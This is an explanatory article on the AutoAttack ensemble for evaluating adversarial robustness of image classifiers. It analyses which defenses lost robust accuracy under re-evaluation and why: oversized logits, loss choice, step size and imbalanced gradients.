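Croce and Hein describe the ensemble as parameter-free, meaning that nobody adjusts its parameters for a particular defense. APGD's parameters include the momentum weight, the 75% rule, the initial step size and the numbers that determine its checkpoints. FAB uses the default settings of the software library Advertorch, and Square Attack uses those of its original code.

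Fixed settings cannot be ideal for every model. On five models, for example, a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ beat APGD. The budget is also a compromise, since Square Attack follows a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stops after 5,000, before the squares reach their smallest size.

Public challenges offer a way to judge how much the fixed settings weaken AutoAttack. The developers of two defenses published their networks, invited others to attack them and listed the best results. Some entrants used far more computation than AutoAttack does. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the lowest robust accuracy on the list in 2020 was 44.03%, and AutoAttack reached 44.04%. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, the lowest listed accuracy was 53.07%, and AutoAttack reached 53.08%. On MNIST, AutoAttack fell a quarter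 of a point short of the record for Mądry's network but beat the TRADES record of 93.33% by about half a point, reaching 92.81%. These results are strong evidence that the fixed settings work well on adversarially trained networks, but weaker evidence that they work well on defenses that mask gradients, where a fixed attack has more ways to fail.

Croce and Hein's code includes two versions besides the standard one. AutoAttack+ adds untargeted DLR and FAB attacks and gives all the untargeted gradient attacks five restarts. The version for randomized models runs only untargeted APGD, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, and averages each gradient over 20 computations, a technique known as expectation over transformation.

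### The change to targeted attacks in August 2020

The first version of AutoAttack used untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and untargeted FAB. Its three gradient-based attacks each had five restarts. In August 2020, Croce and Hein switched the DLR and FAB attacks to targeted versions, which they said would make the evaluation faster, more accurate and practical for datasets with many classes.

They published results for 33 deterministic models before and after the change. The targeted ensemble was stronger on 24 of them, but rarely by much, lowering robust accuracy by at most 2.14 points. It made no difference on four and was weaker on five, where robust accuracy was at most 0.51 points higher.

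Switching to targeted versions sometimes improved the individual attacks far more than the ensemble. Pang and colleagues built a defense from three networks trained to differ in useful ways. Untargeted APGD on the DLR loss reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 8.61%, and targeted APGD reduced it to 1.74%. With FAB, the switch lowered robust accuracy from 4.54% to 2.45%. Part of the gain may come from using nine runs instead of five. But the targeted runs are also more varied, because each one aims at a different wrong class, while untargeted runs may all end up at the same one.

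The change probably also explains an inconsistency in the final paper. AutoAttack failed to reduce the reported accuracy of one model according to the abstract but two according to the introduction, which still mentions the five restarts. The introduction most likely describes the results from before the change, when there were two exceptions. With the untargeted attacks, a model by Alayrac and colleagues kept a robust accuracy of 56.92%, above the 56.30% they had reported after an unusually thorough evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. The targeted attacks lowered the figure to 56.03%, so the only remaining exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, at 52.84% against a reported 52.81%.

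### Why one attack is not enough

An image counts toward an ensemble's robust accuracy only if it survives every attack, so the ensemble's figure cannot be higher than the robust accuracy left by its strongest attack alone. It is lower when another attack succeeds on images where the strongest one fails. On the defense by Pang and colleagues, the four attacks separately left robust accuracies of 5.02%, 1.74%, 2.45% and 29.52%, and together they left 1.02%.

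An evaluator can run the attacks in order, trying each one only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. This takes less time than running every attack on every image and gives essentially the same robust accuracy.

Diversity matters even more when an attack fails altogether. For each attack, Croce and Hein looked for the model on which it fell furthest short of the best attack in the ensemble. The largest shortfalls were:

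| Attack | Largest shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| APGD on the targeted DLR loss | 12 |
| Targeted FAB | 59 |
| Square Attack | 70 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89 |

The shortfall for APGD on cross-entropy is almost as large as possible, so anyone relying on that attack alone could have declared a model highly robust when another attack fooled it on nearly every image. FAB's worst result was on a classifier with discontinuous outputs by Xiao and colleagues. FAB left its accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on untouched images, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. APGD on the targeted DLR loss was the safest single choice, though a shortfall of 12 points would still be a serious error.

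The 70-point shortfall given for Square Attack does not match all of the paper's results. It fits a model by Chan and colleagues, on which Square Attack left 71.43% and the best attack left 0.53%. But in the appendix, Croce and Hein list a second model by Pang and colleagues, the one without adversarial training, on which Square Attack left 88.55% and targeted APGD left 0.01%, which would be a shortfall of more than 88 points.

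Croce and Hein may have calculated the maximum from the main results, without the appendix, or the 88.55% may be a misprint. The early version of their paper gives 21.55% for Square Attack on the same model, and the attack's settings did not change. On the companion model with adversarial training, the two versions agree closely, at 29.46% and 29.52%. This agreement makes a misprint or a failed run more likely, but only a fresh run would settle the question. Either way, Square Attack alone can miss nearly every adversarial example that a gradient-based attack finds.

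### Which attacks do the work on newer models

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes. They attacked four models using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three were robust models from the *RobustBench* leaderboard: two convolutional networks trained with extra images from a generative model, and a vision transformer. The fourth was a sparse network that relies on gradient masking.

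The table gives the share of images broken after each stage at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. These runs used neither random starting points nor expectation over transformation.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 transformer | Sparse ResNet-18 with gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + APGD on targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
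| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the three robust models, the two APGD attacks broke nearly every image that the full ensemble broke. In every configuration that Melis and colleagues tried, FAB and Square Attack together broke at most two more images out of 1,000. The APGD attacks accounted for only about 22% of the queries, which in this study include gradient computations as well as submissions to the model. On the WideResNet, they used an average of 1,440 queries per image, compared with 6,683 for the full ensemble.

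Most of the remaining queries go to images that none of the attacks can break. Square Attack uses all 5,000 of its queries on every image that survives. On the WideResNet, 67.8% of the images survived, which works out to 3,390 queries per image when averaged over all the images. Melis and colleagues measured an increase of 3,393 queries.

On the network with gradient masking, adding Square Attack to the rest of the ensemble reduced the share of images that appeared robust from 24.4% to 13.5%. The reduction was about ten points in the other configurations too. FAB added nothing on this network. Random starting points and expectation over transformation changed the full ensemble's success rate by at most half a point on any of the four models.

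Melis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack are not worth the extra computation on standard robust models without gradient masking. Their results support this for the three models they tested, and a developer who wants quick feedback during training could reasonably run APGD alone. The conclusion is harder to apply when judging a new defense, because the evaluation is partly meant to test whether the model masks gradients. The extra queries guard against a failure that the gradient-based attacks alone may not reveal.

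## Which defenses lost the most robust accuracy

Most of the 49 deterministic models lost a few points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a minority lost a large part of what their papers had claimed. The median drop is 3.9 points, but the mean is 10.6 because 13 models account for more than three quarters of all the points lost.

Of the 36 models that lost less than ten points, 28 lost less than five (counting the one whose figure rose slightly) and eight lost between five and ten. Of the 13 that lost more, two lost between 10 and 20 points, three between 20 and 30, and eight more than 30. The ten-point line is convenient but doesn't mark a natural break, since a CIFAR-100 model by Rice and colleagues lost 9.15 points and a model by Pang and colleagues lost 11.52. The widest gap in this part of the list is between 15 and 23 points, with 11 models above it.

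These drops are recalculated from the two columns of results because at least one printed difference is wrong. Croce and Hein print a drop of 2.42 points for an MNIST model by Gowal and colleagues, the same number as in the row above, but their results give 93.88 − 92.83 = 1.05. The correction does not change the median.

### The thirteen largest drops

All 13 models were defenses against $\ell_\infty$-bounded attacks, twelve on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST. No defense against $\ell_2$-bounded attacks lost more than 6.8 points.

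The 13 models came from ten papers. Three of them, by Asgari Taghanaki, Mustafa and Pang, each with colleagues, tried to keep the classes well separated inside the network. Xiao and colleagues changed how each layer passes on its outputs, and Chan and colleagues shaped the network's gradients. In an earlier paper, Pang and colleagues combined several networks. The other four papers modified adversarial training: Wang and Zhang's *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang's feature scattering, and the two rejected submissions, by Zhang and Xu and by Kim and Wang.

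| Defense | Idea | Reported accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | Extra layers that push classes apart | 64.25 | 0.00 | 64.25 |
| Wang and Zhang, network A | Training on altered images and altered labels | 66.9 | 26.93 | 39.97 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Each layer keeps only its largest outputs | 52.4 | 18.50 | 33.90 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019), with adversarial training | Three networks trained to differ | 34.0 | 1.02 | 32.98 |
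| Zhang and Xu | Training on images altered to resemble other examples | 68.7 | 36.45 | 32.25 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Each class confined to its own region of the network's internal features | 32.32 | 0.28 | 32.04 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | A loss that gathers each class around a preset center | 31.4 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | Three networks trained to differ | 30.4 | 0.00 | 30.40 |
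| Wang and Zhang, network B | Training on altered images and altered labels | 58.6 | 29.35 | 29.25 |
| Zhang and Wang | Training images altered jointly as a group | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Kim and Wang | Adversarial training with a restrained attack | 57.23 | 34.22 | 23.01 |
| Chan and colleagues | Gradients trained to resemble images | 15.5 | 0.26 | 15.24 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | A loss that gathers each class around a preset center | 55.0 | 43.48 | 11.52 |

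The budget is 8/255 for most of the CIFAR-10 models, 0.031 for the one by Xiao and colleagues, and 0.02 for the two 2019 models by Pang and colleagues.

### Broken defenses and overstated ones

The size of the drop does not show very well how badly a defense failed, since a model can't lose more robust accuracy than was reported for it. Chan and colleagues reported only 15.5%, so a drop of 15.24 points left their model with almost none. Zhang and Xu's model lost twice as many points and still classified more than a third of the images correctly.

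The accuracy that remains after the attack is more informative. Six of the 13 models kept a robust accuracy of about 1% or less: both 2019 models by Pang and colleagues, their 2020 model without adversarial training, and the models by Asgari Taghanaki, Mustafa and Chan, each with colleagues. These defenses are broken, because an attacker within the stated budget can make the model misclassify nearly every image, about as one would expect from a network with no defense. Pang's two 2019 models failed even though their budget of 0.02, about 5/255, was smaller than the usual one.

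The other seven kept between 18% and 43% robust accuracy. Their papers overstated their robustness, but AutoAttack did not show that they had none. All seven had reported higher robust accuracy than the 47.04% listed for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but under AutoAttack they all fell below that network's 44.04%. Their reported results are therefore no longer evidence that they improved on ordinary adversarial training.

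A stronger attack could still break a defense that AutoAttack showed only to be overstated. The model by Xiao and colleagues is the obvious candidate. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% robust accuracy, but Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images when Croce and Hein ran it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts.

Ordinary adversarial training and its close relatives lost much less robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' networks lost 3.00 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on MNIST, and the TRADES networks lost 3.35 and 2.79. Faster versions that use less compute, by Shafahi and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues, lost 4.72 and 2.85 points on CIFAR-10, respectively. Drops of this size are too small to change one's opinion of the method.

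Adding adversarial training to another defense gave mixed results. A network trained with the 2020 loss by Pang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0% without adversarial training, and another had 43.48% with it. This suggests that adversarial training supplied nearly all of the robustness, although the two networks also differ in depth. Adding adversarial training to the three-network defense from 2019 raised robust accuracy only from 0% to 1.02%. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone. They explain that a model trained against an attack that often fails to find adversarial examples will not resist a stronger one.

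### How the ranking changed

The large drops matter most for judging which ideas were best. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the same budget of 8/255, so these models can be ranked. The table lists the ten with the highest reported accuracy, plus the network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Model | Reported accuracy (%) | Rank | AutoAttack (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 1 | 36.45 | 17 |
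| Wang and Zhang, network A | 66.9 | 2 | 26.93 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 3 | 59.53 | 1 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 4 | 36.64 | 16 |
| Wang and Zhang, network B | 58.6 | 5 | 29.35 | 21 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58 | 6 | 53.42 | 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 57.4 | 7 | 54.92 | 3 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 8 | 34.22 | 19 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 56.30 | 9 | 56.03 | 2 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 55.0 | 10 | 43.48 | 11 |
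| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 17 | 44.04 | 10 |

Four of the five defenses with the highest published robust accuracy fell to 16th place or lower under AutoAttack. Zhang and Xu's model had the highest published figure in early 2020, but in the re-evaluation it scored 23 points below the model by Carmon and colleagues, who had added unlabeled images to adversarial training.

Sixteen models had higher reported accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but only nine still beat it under AutoAttack. The best of those nine had mostly improved adversarial training by using more training data. Alayrac and colleagues used extra images, and Hendrycks and colleagues started from a network already trained on another dataset.

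The four models that fell from the top five come from three papers that share an author, Haichao Zhang, and modify adversarial training in related ways. Because the failures are not independent, they are weaker evidence about new defenses in general than four unrelated failures would be. They are still a serious problem for anyone using the ranking, since one family of defenses with inflated figures held four of the top five places.

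The published order was fairly reliable for the 16 models that lost less than ten points. When only those 16 are ranked, no model's position by AutoAttack's figure is more than three places from its position by reported accuracy. Most of them dropped by similarly small amounts.

The same problem was milder on MNIST. A model by Atzmon and colleagues had the highest reported robust accuracy, 97.35%, but came fifth under AutoAttack with 90.85%. A model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained to be provably robust came first with 93.96%. Its proven lower bound is 93.32%, so a stronger attack could reduce its robust accuracy by at most another 0.64 points.

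High accuracy on untouched images was some warning that a model's claimed robustness might be overstated. Seven of the 25 models classified more untouched CIFAR-10 images correctly than Carmon and colleagues' model, which scored 89.69%, and all seven lost at least 15 points of robust accuracy. But high accuracy on untouched images does not prove that a robustness claim is false. In late 2020, Gowal and colleagues released a larger network, trained with additional data, that reached 91.10% on untouched images and 65.88% under AutoAttack.

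### The figure that AutoAttack did not lower

Qin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network to keep its loss nearly linear around each image. They reported 52.81% robust accuracy, and the AutoAttack evaluation gave 52.84%, a difference of three images out of 10,000.

Their own evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image, whereas AutoAttack uses at most 1,900. AutoAttack still found almost as many adversarial examples with about a twentieth of the gradient steps.

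It is also better evidence about the evaluation by Qin and colleagues than about their defense. Four models at the same perturbation budget lost robust accuracy in the re-evaluation and were still more robust than theirs. If the original and re-evaluated figures refer to the same network and images, the original 52.81% is the better estimate of true robust accuracy because it is lower.

Few evaluations were nearly as thorough. *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) reports that some of the figures published by Rice and colleagues came from PGD with ten steps and no restarts. Yet the CIFAR-10 model by Rice and colleagues lost only 4.58 points at 8/255. On adversarially trained networks, an attack that needs little compute seems to give a somewhat high but usable figure.

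### Models added later

Jin and Rinard's defense lost more robust accuracy than any in the original study. They wanted a network that behaves the same way throughout the neighborhood of an image, whether or not its answer is right, and they tried to train one without generating adversarial examples. For each training image, they chose a random pattern of changes that used the full budget and made two copies, one with the pattern added and one with it subtracted. These copies lie at opposite corners of the allowed set. A penalty during training discouraged the network from activating different internal units at the two corners. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training.

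In March 2020, Jin and Rinard reported a robust accuracy of 70.08% at 8/255 for their defense, more than 13 points above the best of the other defenses they listed. They used a substantial attack, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts. Croce and Hein later added the released network to a table on their project page, with a reported accuracy of 71.22%. AutoAttack reduced this to 1.35%, which means the PGD attack had missed adversarial examples for about 70% of the test images.

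The project table eventually included 19 CIFAR-10 models that were not in the 2020 paper, all evaluated under $\ell_\infty$ threat models. Of these, 17 had a reported accuracy. For 12 of the 17, the reported accuracy is within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's figure, including seven for which the two match to the hundredth. For the remaining five of the 17, AutoAttack's figure is between 0.85 and 69.87 points lower than the reported one.

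The two groups also differ by date. The five that lost accuracy come from papers that were public by the end of March 2020, the month AutoAttack appeared. Of the 12 that match, ten come from papers first posted between April and November 2020, and two entered the table through requests on the project page. The figures agree to the hundredth, almost certainly because the defenses' inventors had begun to run AutoAttack themselves. This made reported figures comparable, a real improvement over a ranking led by models that classified barely a third of images correctly under attack. But the agreement isn't independent confirmation, since running the same attack twice should give nearly the same answer. On CIFAR-100, two models by Gowal and colleagues still lost 0.82 and 0.64 points.

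Researchers continued to cite older figures for a while. A model by Wang, Zou and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 65.04%, which AutoAttack reduced to 56.29%. When Jin and Rinard revised their paper, they evaluated their own network with AutoAttack but still cited 65.04% as the best published result for a variant of PGD training.

Croce and Hein stopped maintaining their CIFAR tables in September 2021. By then the RobustBench leaderboard, which had started from the same results, had replaced them.

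### How the authors of affected defenses responded

The clearest correction also comes from Jin and Rinard, who retitled their paper *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* and made much lower claims in the revised version. Their new network classifies 69.95% of untouched images correctly, down from 90.91%. Its robust accuracy is 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack+, the version of the ensemble that requires more computation. They say they chose the ensemble because an attack without parameters is harder to misconfigure.

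They also trained a smaller network that they could check exactly. Its certified accuracy was 21.04% and its accuracy under PGD was 25.56%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. This evidence is much harder to overturn than the original 70% figure, but it supports a far lower accuracy.

There is indirect evidence of what the authors thought for three of the ten papers behind the 13 largest drops. Tramèr and colleagues independently broke the defense by Xiao and colleagues and both defenses by Pang and colleagues. Before publishing, they contacted the groups behind all thirteen defenses in their study and offered to share code or adversarial examples. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. For at least two of the three papers, the authors must therefore have accepted that their defenses were vulnerable, although to attacks designed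 for those defenses and not to AutoAttack.

Researchers who privately acknowledged an attack did not always correct the record publicly. In late 2025, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, the code page for the 2020 loss by Pang, Xu and colleagues, still described the method as producing more robust models without hurting ordinary accuracy, and did not mention either re-evaluation. The page does include instructions that users must replace the attack's loss function by hand to run an adaptive attack.

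Pang's later work reflects the change in practice more clearly. In October 2020, he and other colleagues posted a paper that studied the settings used in adversarial training and did not propose a new kind of defense. They reported 54.39% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network, and Croce and Hein list the same figure for AutoAttack.

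## Drops explained by logit scale, loss function and step size

Croce and Hein explain the failure of only a few of the models they tested. They trace one case to very large logits, attribute another to discontinuous outputs, and think another group of defenses probably made the loss hard for gradient-based attacks to maximize. For the other models, they report only each attack's result, so readers have to infer the cause.

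### Comparing the separate results

Comparing a defense's reported robust accuracy with its accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy helps show whether the original attack was poorly tuned or used an unsuitable loss. Most defense papers of the time used PGD or a weaker relative, usually with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD is a well-tuned version of PGD. If APGD leaves about the same robust accuracy as the paper reported, the original attack was probably well tuned and the problem is the loss. If APGD leaves far less, the original attack probably had too few steps or a poor step size.

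The other attacks narrow the cause down. When APGD on the targeted DLR loss breaks many images that cross-entropy could not, the model's gradients are usable and cross-entropy was making poor use of them. When Square Attack does best, the gradients themselves are suspect, because that attack works without them. (A lead for Square Attack means less on MNIST, where it did best or tied for best on all nine models, including one with ordinary adversarial training.)

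The table gives the percent accuracy under each attack of the 13 models with the largest drops. In the first seven rows, APGD with cross-entropy beat the original evaluation by less than a point or not at all.

| Defense | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
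| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 |
| Kim and Wang | 57.23 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 |
| Wang and Zhang, network A | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 |
| Wang and Zhang, network B | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 |
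| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019) | 30.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 |
| Pang and colleagues (2019), with adversarial training | 34.0 | 5.02 | 1.74 | 2.45 | 29.52 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |

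A better-run cross-entropy attack would not have exposed the weaknesses of the first seven models. On the last six, it would have lowered the reported robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Square Attack was clearly the strongest attack only on Xiao and colleagues' model, which has discontinuous outputs.

Such comparisons suggest a cause but don't establish it, because the reported figure may refer to a different network and Croce and Hein generally do not list the attacks behind it. Changing one setting of an attack while holding the others fixed is a stronger test. Croce and Hein's comparison of PGD and APGD allows this for every $\ell_\infty$ model, because they varied the loss and the step size separately.

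### Logits too large for cross-entropy

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a large constant can make the cross-entropy gradient disappear without changing any of the classifier's answers. Differentiating the loss shows why:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1-p_y$ equals the sum of the probabilities of the wrong classes. Substituting this gives

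$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each term of the cross-entropy gradient pushes the image toward one wrong class and away from the correct one, with a weight equal to the probability of that wrong class. When the model is very confident in the correct class, all these weights are tiny. Their size alone wouldn't matter, because PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ threat model uses only the sign of the gradient. But neural networks usually run in single precision, which can't represent positive values below about $10^{-45}$. Smaller weights become zero, and if they all do, the gradient has no sign for PGD to use.

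Suppose a three-class model produces the logits 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. The table shows the probabilities computed in single precision when all the logits are scaled up by the same factor.

| Logits | Probability of correct class | Second class | Third class | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 | −0.4 |
| 100, 80, 50 | 1 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | −0.4 |
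| 1000, 800, 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the second row, the correct class's probability is only two billionths below 1, a difference too small for single precision to represent. The factor $p_y-1$ in the first formula therefore becomes zero, and the computed gradient loses the part that would lower the correct logit. In the last row, the exact probabilities of the wrong classes are about $10^{-87}$ and $10^{-217}$. Both round to zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero. The DLR loss is −0.4 in every row.

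Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack far more effective.

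In the main evaluation, the model classified 81.30% of untouched images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under APGD on cross-entropy and to 41.16% under APGD on the targeted DLR loss. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have overstated the model's robustness by almost 40 points. Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, only about three points above AutoAttack's 40.22%, so their evaluation must have avoided this problem somehow. Very large logits explain why one of the four attacks failed on this model, but they don't explain much of the drop from the reported figure to AutoAttack's.

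Changing the step size has no effect in such a case, because the attack multiplies it by a gradient of zero. When Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD, plus APGD, on this model with cross-entropy, all seven attacks left robust accuracy at exactly 78.94%. Switching PGD to the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss lowered it to between 40.21% and 42.30%. The gradient of that loss is $\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y$ for the best wrong class $i$, which has no probability factor that could round to zero. Croce and Hein warn, though, that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat the CW loss too.

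### The defense built around class centers

The 2020 defense by Pang and colleagues has similar trouble with cross-entropy, but the scale of the logits may not be the full explanation. Its network turns an image into a vector of features, $g(x)$, and each class has a preset center, $\mu_i$. The classifier chooses the class with the nearest center, so its logits are negative squared distances:

$$z_i = -\|g(x)-\mu_i\|^2$$

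Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap of 200, as in the last row of the example above, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. On the version without adversarial training, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD on the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, which should repair the gradient, but this lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the cross-entropy loss and moved the features directly toward the center of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

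A standard loss turned out to work almost as well as this tailored one. Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with the CW loss, and it left between 0.47% and 1.88%, depending on the step size and momentum. The algebra makes this unsurprising. Writing $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $g$, the gradient of the CW loss for this defense is

$$\nabla_x(z_i - z_y) = 2J^{\top}(\mu_i-\mu_y)$$

which moves the features from the correct center straight toward the rival one. The cross-entropy gradient adds up these same directions for all nine wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. With the original logits, the weights round to zero. After division by a large constant they become nearly equal, and the attack pulls toward nine centers at once. That may be why dividing the logits helped so little, though Tramèr and colleagues did not test this explanation.

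At nearly the same budget, PGD on cross-entropy left about 24% accuracy in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments but more than 85% in Croce and Hein's. Neither paper explains the difference. Small differences in software could matter a great deal when an attack depends on whether tiny numbers round to zero, but the two groups may also have attacked different networks.

For the adversarially trained version, PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy near 56% at every step size, close to the 55.0% that Pang and colleagues had reported. Switching to the CW loss lowered it to about 44%, close to AutoAttack's 43.48%. The choice of loss therefore accounts for nearly all of this model's drop.

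### Defenses on which small steps fail

Changing the loss was not enough to reveal the weaknesses of five models from four related papers. These papers covered feature scattering (Zhang and Wang), adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu), sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang) and bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang). The last paper supplied two of the models.

Zhang and Wang reported 60.6% robust accuracy for feature scattering. A single run of APGD on cross-entropy gave 64.42%, so their own attack was slightly stronger. Untargeted APGD on the DLR loss, with five restarts, lowered accuracy to 48.96%. Targeting one wrong class at a time lowered it to 37.29%, and the full ensemble lowered it to 36.64%. Measured from the reported 60.6%, changing the loss and adding targets account for almost equal shares of the 24-point drop, and the other attacks account for less than a point.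 On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the same four evaluations gave 44.75%, 46.03%, 44.28% and 44.04%, so the choice of attack hardly mattered there.

The step size also affects these five models in an unusual way. A step of $2\varepsilon$ spans the whole allowed range, so it moves any color value to the edge or past it, and the projection clips any excess. PGD with this step size and no momentum can therefore only jump between corners of the allowed set and cannot reach the points in between.

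On a smooth loss, an oversized step does worse than a moderate one. When the oversized step does best, the local slope must be a poor guide to where the loss is high. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such a step to an "informed random search" and think the defenses where it does best have probably made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient-based attacks.

Their results make it possible to separate this problem from that of large logits. The baseline in the table is PGD on cross-entropy with a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, and the other runs change either the loss or the step size. All runs used 100 iterations and five restarts.

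| Model | Cross-entropy, step $\varepsilon/4$ | CW loss, step $\varepsilon/4$ | Cross-entropy, step $2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 78.94 | 40.28 | 78.94 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 85.73 | 0.54 | 85.67 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020), with adversarial training | 56.04 | 44.41 | 56.22 |
| Zhang and Wang | 66.79 | 55.30 | 57.31 |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.42 | 66.61 | 62.52 |
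| Kim and Wang | 58.24 | 55.90 | 51.29 |
| Wang and Zhang, network A | 69.10 | 65.86 | 61.03 |
| Wang and Zhang, network B | 60.61 | 58.42 | 54.96 |
| Mądry and colleagues (CIFAR-10) | 44.83 | 45.82 | 46.46 |

On the models by Atzmon et al. and Pang et al., changing the loss made a large difference and changing the step size made almost none, which is expected when the cross-entropy gradient is at fault. On the other five defenses, the oversized step helped the attack by 5.7 to 9.5 points. The CW loss helped by less than 5 points on four of them and by 11.5 on feature scattering. Neither change brought any of the five close to AutoAttack's figures of 27% to 37%.

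Step size can matter much more with other losses. On Wang and Zhang's network B, PGD with the DLR loss left 61.40% robust accuracy at a step of $\varepsilon/10$ and 38.23% at $2\varepsilon$. Someone using the small step would have concluded that the reported 58.6% was sound.

An oversized step that works best is only a warning sign, and it is worth checking with more than one loss. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, the oversized step gave a stronger attack than a step of $\varepsilon/10$ with the DLR loss (44.62% against 57.45% robust accuracy) but a slightly weaker one with the CW loss (42.30% against 40.37%). The difficulty seems to come from combining that model with the DLR loss.

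### Imbalanced gradients as an explanation

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, proposed a mechanism for failures of this kind. An attack can increase the CW loss by raising the highest wrong logit or by lowering the correct one. At some pixels the two require opposite changes, and the attack makes the change with the larger gradient. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one gradient dominates so strongly that it pushes the attack in a poor direction.

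They illustrate this with an input that is a single number, initially 0, which the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and 2. Increasing the number lowers the correct class's logit steeply at first, so the attack moves to 2, where the classifier is still correct. At −2, the classifier would have chosen the wrong class. The gradient of the wrong class's logit always pointed toward −2, but it was too small to change the attack's direction.

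To measure imbalance in an image, Ma and colleagues take the pixel values at which the two parts of the gradient disagree in sign. They add up the size of the loss gradient over the values where the wrong logit dominates ($r_1$) and over those where the correct logit dominates ($r_2$). The gradient imbalance ratio is

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\ \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

A ratio of 1 means neither part dominates overall. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, some defenses had much higher ratios than either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Ma and colleagues then examine highly imbalanced models from the same four papers as the five models above.

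They then ran 20-step PGD with each part of the loss separately. On the ordinary adversarially trained network, either part alone made a weaker attack than the full loss, as expected. On the four defenses, only raising the best wrong logit worked better than using the full loss. Cross-entropy did about as well as only lowering the correct logit, which suggests that this part dominates cross-entropy too. In one example from the adversarial interpolation model, the loss was flat in the direction that lowers the correct logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction. Such a flat region would explain why small steps make no progress and large ones do better.

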